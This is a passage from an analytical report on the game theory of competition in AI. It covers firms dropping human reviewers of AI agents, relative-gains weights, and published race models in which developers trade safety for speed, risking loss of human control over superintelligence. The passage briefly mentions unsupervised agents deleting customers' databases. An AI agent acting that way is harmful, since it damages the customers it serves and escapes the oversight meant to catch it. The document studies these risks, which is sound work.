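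One reply is that the comfort is only an artifact of how the utility is written. Grieco's version, own payoff plus k times the gap, leads to exactly the same choices when k = w/(1 − w). In his version a cut changes the firm's utility by

(1 + k)·(a − p) + (1 + 2k)·t − h

The shared harm now counts in full, but private gains and losses count more than once and transfers count more still. With k = 1, which is the same as w = 0.5, a dollar of shared harm counts as one dollar, a dollar saved on reviewers as two, and a dollar taken from the rival as three. A firm with this utility cares about the disaster as much as anyone would, but it also cares about the gap between itself and its rival, which the disaster does not change. Shared harm can therefore lose influence on the decision even if no firm takes pleasure in a rival's losses.

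An employment contract can also lead a manager to discount losses that her firm shares with a rival, even if she feels no rivalry. Suppose her bonus depends on her firm's profit minus half of the rival's profit. If an accident costs both firms $200,000, the figure behind her bonus falls by only $100,000. Firms do use contracts that compare managers with their peers, partly to avoid punishing them for things outside their control. *Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk* (2019) presents an industry model in which such contracts arise because shareholders and managers share risk. In the model, the contracts push managers towards investments that are correlated across firms, which increases the risk that many firms fail together, and leverage amplifies the effect. This result is theoretical and concerns investment, and the managers choose to share a risk with their peers rather than inflict one on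 them, but it does show that the way people are paid can lead them to discount common losses.

A weakness of the accounting reply is that the same utility function also implies sabotage. If the function is right, a firm with w = 0.5 would pay 49 cents to have a dollar of its rival's money destroyed, since that widens the gap. Both ways of writing the function give this result, because they imply the same choices in every case. Someone who accepts the discount on shared harm as harmless bookkeeping must therefore accept the sabotage too, or explain why the function applies to one and not the other.

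A trailing competitor with a strong concern for standing would rather see the whole industry ruined than come second. Suppose that A has cut oversight and B has not, so that A earns 9 and B earns 6, and that a disaster would lead to a ban on AI agents that reduced both to 0. The disaster would cost B 6 and A 9. B would welcome it if 9w exceeded 6, which means if w, the weight B puts on A's earnings, were above two thirds.

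The best-known AI race model rules this out by assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams give up some safety to finish first. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 1 it is equally bad, so a losing team may be indifferent between the two but never prefers the disaster. The linear utility with w has no such limit. Bova and colleagues note that the disaster need not be existential, and suggest the example of a complete ban on the technology, which would affect all firms equally.

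The objection that real competitors would not follow the utility function so far can be turned into a formula of its own. Suppose a firm cares about winning customers from its rival, and so counts the transfer 1 + w times, but takes no account of damage to the rival that brings it no customers. It then counts shared harm in full, and its tipping point is

(p + h − a − t) / t

In the example this weight is 0.5 instead of 0.25. It reaches 1 at a shared harm of 3, and above that the firm won't cut oversight at any weight up to 1. Under the base game's formula, a few competitors with weights near 1 would still cut, however large the harm. The two formulas give the same result for most competitors when the shared harm is very large. They differ when the harm is moderate, such as a run of accidents that makes hotels wary of booking software, because competitors in the base game then cut oversight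 at lower weights.

Laboratory experiments can help tell the two formulas apart, because economists have studied a game with harm but no transfer. Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, asked people to divide money between themselves and a common investment that paid a return to everyone in the group. In the relevant version, each unit invested returns about 1.43 units to every member, including the investor, so investing everything is the dominant choice for anyone who wants the most money. But a player who keeps a unit gains 1, loses 1.43 and makes each of the others lose 1.43. She therefore gains 1 relative to each of them, which makes withholding everything the dominant choice for anyone who wants to rank first.

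In the terms of the base game, withholding a unit has a real gain of 1, a shared harm of 1.43, and no transfer or private loss. If players compare themselves with the average of the others, the tipping point is 0.43/1.43 = 0.3. A player who cares about gains taken from others but not about mere damage to them has no reason to withhold and should invest everything. Deliberate withholding is therefore evidence that some people discount a loss because others bear it too.

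Subjects in Japan fell well short of full investment. The shortfall was at least as large as the excess over zero in the version where keeping the money pays best, and Saijo and Nakamura attributed it to spite. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai, in groups of seven. Each student had 10 units to keep or invest in every round. The Shanghai students invested significantly more than the Japanese. When the high-return rounds came second, statistical tests put mean investment below 9.3 units in Shanghai and below 7.7 in Japan. When those rounds came first, the limits were 7.7 and 6.1.

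Mistakes may explain part of the shortfall. Nobody can invest more than 10 units, so any mistake in the high-return version looks like spite. Subjects in both countries also invested less when they played that version first, after only a few practice rounds. Confusion less easily explains why, in the Japanese data, people who invested little responded less favorably than the others did when the rest of the group had invested a lot in the previous round.

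Results from other countries were mixed. Saijo and colleagues cite a replication in Canada that found no spiteful behavior, a comparison in which Japanese subjects acted more spitefully than Americans, and another in which Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States differed little. In Shanghai, a questionnaire after the experiment showed that more than half of the students had noticed that withholding would put them ahead of the others, but had invested anyway because they wanted to earn as much as possible. People can evidently notice a chance to gain rank without acting on it, although these students took home about $11 each and could harm one another by only a few cents at a time.

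## AI race models that penalise losing to a rival

Published models of AI races usually include the wish to beat a rival in the payoffs as enmity, the loss a competitor suffers when a rival finishes first. None of these models has a variable for human oversight. They have a safety level, and a competitor that lowers it moves faster, which is also why a firm would cut oversight. Enmity resembles the relative weight w, but it also includes what a purely self-interested competitor would lose by coming second.

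### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster.

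Lowering s by 0.1 raises a team's score as much as an extra 0.1 of capability would. That can decide the race if μ is 0.5, because the teams are then close together, but it seldom matters if μ is 10.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any rival's, so all teams choose the same safety level s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and seeing a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance is worth (ε/μ)·e·s.
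- It would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(e·n)

or full safety if this is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway. If every team knows all the capabilities, only the lead Δ of the best team over the second matters. The second team can overtake only by being Δ less safe than the leader, which would give it a payoff of s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without tempting the second team to overtake it.

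The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams with μ = 1, computed from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk, whatever the teams know about capabilities. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Whether it is lower when each team knows only its own capability or when each knows both depends on μ and e. At μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows its rival's.

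The risk in the middle column stays above a third for any enmity above zero, however small. If everyone took full precautions, the weakest team would be certain to lose, so even a slight wish to win would lead it to cut its precautions a little. Slightly stronger teams would then cut theirs to stay ahead of it, and so on up the scale.

Extra teams usually increase the danger. When e = 1, μ = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because a weak team is then less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

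### Races that luck can decide

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is minute. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. State i has the score kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ, as before, and wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m·(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

The decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a lead in score raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, all competitors are equally likely to win. A competitor with a lead of 0.15 wins 68% of the time at m = 5 and 82% at m = 10. As m approaches infinity, the model reduces to the earlier one.

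Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. If both states know that they are equally capable, a small cut ε raises a state's chance of winning by ε·m/4. This is worth e·s times as much in payoff, and it costs ε/2 in added risk in the races the state would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = 2/(m·e)

again up to a maximum of 1. This formula is new algebra from their utility function, since they solve the general case numerically. With e = 0.5, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 at m = 5 and 0.4 at m = 10. In the model without luck, two equally capable teams that know it take no precautions at all.

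Luck also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate races with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. If m is above about 6, knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier than knowing only one's own, because states that discover they are level both cut sharply. If m is lower, this knowledge makes the race safer, because laggards who see how far behind they are gain little from cutting. (For very large m, the article states that public knowledge is riskier when μ is above ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a square in place of the cube when μ is at least 1 + e, and the case of μ = 2 and e = 1 above agrees with the square.)

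The atomic bomb illustrates the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. That fits the model, but by then it was also at war with Germany, which would have raised enmity.

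Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. The winner's share of influence on overall safety is γ, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. When neither state knows any capability, the chosen safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). At e = 0.9, it falls by 45% if the loser matters as much as the winner, unless it was already at the maximum. A state that cuts safety gets all the extra speed but, if it wins, bears only part of the extra risk. This case is closer to human oversight than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company's unsupervised agents can delete a customer's database whether or not the company leads the market.

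The article gives two reasons why enmity may be high. The first is that the states may be bitter rivals, which leads them to cut more corners. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. The second is that the technology may give its owner a large advantage. A new fighter jet gives only a small one, so even bitter rivals have little reason to rush it. Only the first reason concerns relative standing.

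### Laggards and safety gains that backfire

A competitor that is behind may cut corners to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models a race in which two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so e means the same in both models.

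Stafford and colleagues look at the safest equilibrium in each case and find that more enmity never makes it safer. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with its current technology, it deploys early and takes more risk than it would if the two were level. Under conditions they spell out, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when the product of enmity and the probability that the less capable technology ends the race is high enough.

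Making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they can build if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states stop waiting.

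Stafford and colleagues apply this result to human oversight. They write that major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of mistakes without a "human in the loop". Partial advances in safety could lead governments to remove that person while substantial risks remain. By the same logic, a firm might dismiss its reviewers once an automated check is good enough to make the saving worthwhile, even if the check still misses serious errors.

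### A choice between racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Each of two states either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if control is lost. The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1 and is different from the relative weight w. The loss C can be any size and falls on both states.

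A fourth quantity, σ, sets how much luck affects the race. It equals 1/m, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins.

Suppose the states are equally capable and σ = 0.1. The figures below are computed from the paper's formulas.

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%, which adds 0.318·W to its expected payoff. Racing also carries a 15% risk of disaster in the 82% of cases where the state wins, and each disaster turns a payoff of 1 into −C. This lowers the expected payoff by 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C), or about 0.123·(1 + C). Racing is therefore the better choice if W exceeds about 0.386·(1 + C).

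If the rival races, a state that pauses wins only 18% of the time, and pausing removes the risk only when it wins. Most of the danger comes from the rival. Racing is therefore the better choice at a much lower advantage, when W exceeds about 0.101·(1 + C). The best choice depends on what the rival does, so this game has two thresholds instead of the base game's one.

For equal states, the general conditions are

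- against a rival that pauses: W·(1 − exp(−B))/2 > (1 − s)(1 + C)
- against a rival that races: s·W·(exp(B) − 1)/2 > (1 − s)(1 + C)

where s is the safety level of a state that races and B = (1 − s)/σ. If one state is ahead, each state's probability of losing when both make the same choice replaces the factor of one half.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Luck (σ) | Racing is dominant if C is below | Pausing is dominant if C is above |
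|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | never | 2.0 |

Between the two values of C, both outcomes are stable, as in the coordination game between the hotel software firms.

If one state is far enough ahead, it may pause while the other races. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a capability lead of 0.3, the leader's best choice is to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard races if C is below about 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. This is the desperate laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe, in a simpler setting. It also fits the 2026 race experiment, where participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

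Roussel and colleagues attribute the coordination game partly to letting C exceed 1, so that a disaster can be far worse than losing. But that was already possible in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a disaster is 1/e times as bad as a rival's victory. Adding C to each payoff and dividing by 1 + C turns the payoffs 1, 1 − W and −C into 1, 1 − e and 0, with

e = W/(1 + C)

A winner's advantage of 1 with C = 4 is thus an enmity (e) of 0.2. At equal capability and σ = 0.1, racing is dominant if e is above 0.386 and pausing is dominant if e is below 0.101.

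The race is a coordination game because states have only two options. Take W = 1 and C = 2.33, so that e = 0.3. If its rival pauses, a state loses by racing at a safety level of 0.85 but gains by cutting safety only to 0.95. A mutual pause is therefore stable if 0.85 is the only alternative, but not if states can make smaller cuts. The rival would respond with cuts of its own, and by the formula s = 2/(m·e) both would end up at a safety level of about 0.67, with a one in three chance of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race between two states that know each other's capabilities has a single equilibrium when safety can take any value. In that equilibrium, equal states keep full safety only if e is 0.2 or less, which at W = 1 means a C of at least 4.

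Roussel and colleagues defend using only two options by arguing that governments decide in broad strokes. That is plausible for a ban on very large training runs, but a firm can cut human oversight gradually, dropping approval for one kind of command this month and another the next. The paper lists intermediate options as an extension for future work.

### From relative weight to enmity

None of the models separates a wish to beat the rival from an ordinary wish for the prize, but the utility with w can do so. The derivation that follows is new. Let the winner's absolute payoff be 1, let a safe loser still get a share g of that, and let a disaster cost each side c. If a competitor subtracts w times its rival's payoff, its utility is

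- 1 − w·g if it wins,
- g − w if the rival wins,
- −c·(1 − w) if there is a disaster.

Dividing by 1 − w·g sets the value of winning to 1, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues, and gives

W = (1 − g)(1 + w)/(1 − w·g)

C = c·(1 − w)/(1 − w·g)

When w = 0, W = 1 − g and C = c, so the enmity is (1 − g)/(1 + c). Even a competitor with no interest in standing can have an enmity as high as 1, if the winner takes everything and a disaster leaves both sides with nothing. A high enmity in these models is therefore not evidence of a high w.

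A higher w raises W and lowers C. The table shows both when a safe loser keeps half the prize (g = 0.5) and a disaster does each side harm equal to five times the value of winning (c = 5). The last column assumes equal capability, σ = 0.1 and a choice between safety levels of 0.85 and 1.

| w | W | C | Enmity, W/(1 + C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.08 | Pausing is dominant |
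| 0.25 | 0.71 | 4.29 | 0.14 | Two stable outcomes |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.23 | Two stable outcomes |
| 0.75 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 0.47 | Racing is dominant |
| 0.9 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.90 | Racing is dominant |

Racing becomes a best response to a racing rival once w exceeds about 0.10, and dominant once w exceeds about 0.69, which is the tipping point w* in this example. If the states could cut safety in small steps, they would start when w reaches about 0.44.

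Raising W while leaving C at 5 would understate the effect of rivalry. Racing would then be dominant only if W exceeded about 2.3, but W cannot rise above 2 even at w = 1, so it would appear that no concern for standing could make racing dominant. A strong enough concern does make it dominant, because the discount on shared harm from the base game lowers C as w rises.

The race that results is a wasteful one, in which the states' absolute payoffs fall from an expected 0.75 each to about −0.11.

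The cap of 1 on W excludes competitors who would prefer an actual disaster to a rival's victory. Once w exceeds g, the payoff from a rival's win, g − w, is negative, so that win is worse than a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. This already happens at w = 0.75 in the table. The condition for preferring an actual disaster is stricter, since w must exceed (g + c)/(1 + c), about 0.92 here, which corresponds to an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention this as possible but leave it outside their paper, and Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues exclude it too.

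### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Whether states could keep to a moratorium depends on which strategic game they are playing. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They also describe an opposing view. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which racing carries such a high risk of losing control of AI, or of war between great powers, that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

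The two views correspond to different ranges of C in the table of thresholds above. For equal states with σ = 0.1 and a winner that takes everything (W = 1), the first view requires C to be below about 1.6. Since total defeat is worth 0 on this scale, the gap between defeat and disaster can then be at most about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. The second view requires C to be between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, trust is no longer a problem because each state would pause without any assurance from the other. Doubts about the value of winning also favor restraint, since racing is never dominant at W = 0.3.

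*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2026), uses a model that Roussel and colleagues describe as bridging the two views, despite the report's title. The model includes what states earn from AI before the race ends, and their beliefs about costs and about when the technology will arrive. These earnings work like the real gain in the base game, so, other things equal, they would make racing attractive at a higher C than the table shows.

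The disagreement also depends on how a moratorium is defined. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one state still builds ASI after a mutual pause, but with full safety, and each state has its usual chance of being the builder. Suppose instead that nobody builds ASI under a moratorium and both states get 0. A state that breaks the moratorium alone then gets, on average, 0.85 − 0.15·c, and its rival gets 0.85·g − 0.15·c.

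With g = 0.5 and c = 5, as in the last table, a state that breaks the moratorium gains 0.10 and its rival loses 0.325, so the state does better by building even if w = 0. It also does better by building if the rival builds, so building is dominant. If both build, each ends up with −0.11 instead of the 0 it would get if both paused. The result is a prisoner's dilemma even without rivalry, whereas under the other definition pausing was dominant at w = 0 with the same values of g and c.

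If the loss from a disaster, c, is 8 instead of 5, a state that breaks the moratorium loses 0.35 and its rival loses 0.775. The tipping point is 0.35/0.775, or about 0.45, by the same rule as in the base game. Below it, the states face a problem of trust, because each would still build if the other did. With a 15% risk of disaster, a state that cares only about its own payoff respects the moratorium when its rival does, provided c is above about 5.7. With a 5% risk, c would have to be above 19.

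The 15% is uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Those answers concern the whole future of AI, so they don't isolate the risk that racing adds to the risk of careful development, which the model assumes is zero.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards restraint because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the safety institutes that governments have founded since, and polls such as one in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. This is good evidence that people worry more, or at least say so more often. But C is the ratio of the disaster's cost to the value of winning, and none of this evidence measures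 how much governments value winning. Governments that expect more danger from superintelligence may also expect more power from it. C also falls as w rises, so a government could fear a disaster more than before and still have a lower C if it also cared more about beating its rival.

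## More than two competitors

Suppose A and B share the hotel market with other suppliers of booking software, so there are n firms in all. Each firm now compares itself with the average of its rivals, and a firm that cuts oversight takes its new customers evenly from all of them. The formula below, like the one for two firms, is new to this report.

When A cuts oversight, its own payoff still changes by a + t − p − h. Each of its n − 1 rivals bears the shared harm and loses an equal part of the transfer, t/(n − 1) + h in total. Cutting is therefore the dominant choice when w exceeds

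w* = (p + h − a − t) / (t/(n − 1) + h)

In the running example (a = 1, t = 2, p = 2, h = 2), A gives up 1 by cutting oversight, however many rivals it has. Cutting makes a single rival 4 poorer but makes each of four rivals only 2.5 poorer, so with four rivals A gains less standing for the same loss, and the tipping point rises from 0.25 to 0.4. A firm with w = 0.35 dismisses its reviewers if it has one or two rivals and keeps them if it has four.

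| Firms (n) | w* in the running example | Payoff to each if all cut | w* with h = 0 and p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.45 | −11 | 4.5 |
| very many | approaches 0.5 | falls without limit | rises without limit |

In the last column, even a competitor that cares only about standing is indifferent between cutting and not cutting when there are three firms, and with four or more no weight up to 1 tips the game. The two cases differ in the private loss, p. If p is below a + t, a firm that cuts alone gets ahead of the average rival however many rivals there are, so some weight below 1 always tips the game. If p is between a + t and a + 2t, cutting puts a firm ahead only when it has few rivals to take customers from.

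With more firms, a race for standing is harder to start but more damaging once it starts. Each firm bears the shared harm from every firm's cut in oversight, so if all n firms cut, each loses p + nh − a. In the running example with ten firms, each loses $2.1 million a year.

### Snidal's argument about numbers

Snidal found the same pattern among states. In his view, relative gains are a good reason to treat a rivalry between two states as a prisoner's dilemma, but they matter less as the number of states grows. Waltz's two-to-one division of a gain can illustrate why. With only two states, the one offered 1 refuses the deal if its weight on standing, w, is above 0.5. With five states, if it compares itself with the average of the other four, its partner's gain of 2 raises that average by only 0.5. The deal is then worth 1 − 0.5w, which is positive for any weight up to 1. Both partners also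 gain relative to the three states outside the deal.

In the exchange by Grieco and colleagues, Grieco objects to Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal responds with a further proof meant to show that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without those assumptions. He accepts that relative gains may still affect which states cooperate with each other when a few states dominate the system.

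His other condition, that the absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma, also matters here. At a real gain of 3, two firms would both cut reviewers for profit alone, and the tipping point is below zero for any number of firms. In the base game, extra competitors can prevent a race only when firms that cared solely about profit would keep their reviewers anyway.

### Rivalries that do not fade

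The tipping point depends heavily on which rivals a firm compares itself with and which rivals' customers it takes. The table gives the tipping point for five firms in the running example.

| | Customers come evenly from all rivals | All customers come from B |
|---|---|---|
| A compares itself with the average rival | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A compares itself with B alone | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The tipping point stays at its two-firm level only if A compares itself with a single rival and the whole transfer comes from that rival. Two governments could be in this position, even if many other countries develop AI, if they see each other as the only serious contender and compete for the same allies and contracts. A firm that compares itself only with B but takes customers evenly from all its rivals is no more tempted to cut oversight than one that compares itself with the average rival.

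The number of competitors also stops mattering when they take nothing from one another and the only damage is a harm that falls on all of them. With t = 0, the tipping point is (p + h − a)/h, which does not contain n. In the spite experiments, the tipping point is 0.3 for a group of seven as well as for a pair. (It would be lower for the larger group if players resented each of the others separately and the resentments added up.) A research project listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, started from the similar claim that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute, when more than two states care about both absolute and relative gains. The project's summary cites a master's dissertation for this and gives no proof, but the algebra of the base game is consistent with the claim.

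Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenges Snidal on different grounds. He argues that states compare percentage gains and that new states usually form when an existing one breaks up. Under these assumptions, he finds that concern for relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation as the number of states rises.

The hotel example shows why the two assumptions matter together. A and B each earn 10, and A's cut costs A 10% of its earnings and B 40%. If B is split into two firms that each earn 5 and bear half of B's losses, each still loses 40%. A's tipping point then stays at 0.25, provided A compares percentages. If the third firm is instead a newcomer that also earns 10, each rival loses 30% and the tipping point rises to 0.33, as in the first table. An AI company that loses a team of founders to a new start-up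 is somewhere between the two cases.

### When the most reckless competitor sets the risk

So far each firm's cut has added its own harm to everyone else's. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a disaster that depends only on the least restrained competitor. His variable x is close to the opposite of human oversight, since in the application to AI it measures what a developer's AI may do independently. Somewhere there is a critical level of x, which nobody knows in advance. If any player exceeds it, a catastrophe follows and every player gets −1. Otherwise one player wins a prize worth b to it and the others get 0. Player i wins with probability

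xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + xₙ^α)

where α sets how much a more powerful technology improves the odds.

Any player whose x is below the highest can raise it to that level without adding risk, because the chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest x. All players therefore choose the same x in any equilibrium without randomization. Whether a shared level is an equilibrium depends only on the player who values the prize most, because that player has the strongest reason to go further. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, since a single player who held back would lower its own odds of winning without making catastrophe less likely. If α is high enough, it is the only equilibrium, even if everyone values the prize very little compared with survival.

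Polborn finds that, in the safest equilibrium, each player beyond the second lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, provided b is at most 1. This condition is mild, because a player with b = 1 would be willing to toss a coin between the prize and the catastrophe. With many players, a slightly higher x is less likely to turn a loss into a win, but the player's own loss in a catastrophe hardly changes, because it dies however many others die with it. A single developer would be safer still, because it would have nobody to beat.

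Polborn illustrates this with an example in which the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. His formula for the safest equilibrium comes from a condition that rules out gains from a slight increase in x, but a player may still gain from a large one. With ten players, b = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 21%. A player that raised its x by 10% would increase the risk to 23%, but its chance of winning if all survive would rise from 10% to 66%, which makes the increase worthwhile at these payoffs. The table compares his formula with new calculations that rule out gains from increases of any size, as his definition of equilibrium requires.

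| Players | Risk by the formula, α = 3 | Corrected risk, α = 3 | Risk by the formula, α = 30 | Corrected risk, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Extra players still reduce the risk in these examples, but by much less when a small advantage decides the contest.

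Polborn's players do not care about standing, but a weight on standing can be added by changing b. Suppose the prize is worth 0.1 in absolute terms and one of two players has w = 0.5. Losing lowers that player's payoff by 0.05, and a catastrophe lowers it by only 0.5 because its rival suffers too. Compared with losing, it gains 0.15 by winning and loses 0.45 in a catastrophe, so its b is one third instead of 0.1. With α = 3, the risk in the safest equilibrium rises from 6.7% to 17.6%, even if the other player does not care about standing. If one of five players has this weight, the risk rises from 4.7% to 9.9%. The effect is smaller with more players, as in the base game, but one competitor that cares about standing is enough to make all of them less careful.

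The result about the number of players holds the most reckless player's valuation fixed, but a larger field is more likely to include someone very reckless. Suppose each player has a one in ten chance of valuing the prize at 1, otherwise values it at 0.1, and knows the other players' valuations. With α = 3, the average risk in the safest equilibrium rises from 11.7% with two players to 14.5% with five.

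### Why other models favor fewer competitors

Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026), which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk of doom when one of them reaches AGI. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway (UChicago Harris 2026). Complete recklessness is an equilibrium in Polborn's earlier model for the same reason, but in that model every player can loosen its restrictions without taking anything from a safety budget.

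In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) isolates another assumption that can reverse the effect of adding competitors. Labs in the model choose how much computing power to use for research, with safety spending fixed at 5%. They race from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab weighs the danger it adds against the benefits of that second point arriving earlier and of better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main version, the danger to the industry at a given common speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of N labs contributes one Nth of it. When there are more labs, each one adds less danger by speeding up, so every lab races harder.

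| Labs | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

The levels are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calibrates the model of the contest so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the effect follows from the assumption about shares of the danger, as long as each further slowdown removes less danger than the one before.

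The same change also reverses the result of the base game. Suppose one firm's cut costs the whole industry 4 in shared harm, however many firms there are, so each bears 4/n. This could happen if wary hotels spend a fixed amount less on booking software. The tipping point is still 0.25 with two firms, but it falls to 0.14 with three and to zero with four. With five firms, each would cut for profit alone. Adding competitors also makes things worse in two other models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually add to the danger, and in *The AI Layoff Trap*, automation becomes dominant above a critical number of firms.

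When agents delete customers' records, each new firm that runs them without review adds more accidents, so neither Polborn's assumption nor Gan's main one fits. Gan also models a case in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The incentive to race is then strongest with three labs and weaker with four or five, so labs may race less hard as the field grows past three. By his formula, five labs have the same incentive to race as two and would choose the same speed, but the cumulative hazard would be two and a half times as high because there are more sources of danger.

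## Competitors who meet repeatedly

The labs in Gan's model choose their research speed once, and the firms in the base game also decide once. A voluntary pledge to slow down doesn't hold among such labs, because Gan shows that at the speed that is best for the group, each lab would gain by speeding up. But real firms decide every year and can respond to what a rival did the year before. A firm may then keep its reviewers even if its weight on standing is above the tipping point, because cutting them would lead its rival to do the same.

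### How patient the firms must be

Suppose A and B play the base game every year, and each keeps oversight as long as the other does. If either cuts it, both cut it for good from the next year on. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a firm puts on next year relative to this year. It combines the firm's patience with the chance that the rivalry continues. If a firm values next year's money at 95% of this year's and there is a 10% chance that the rivalry ends before then, δ is about 0.86.

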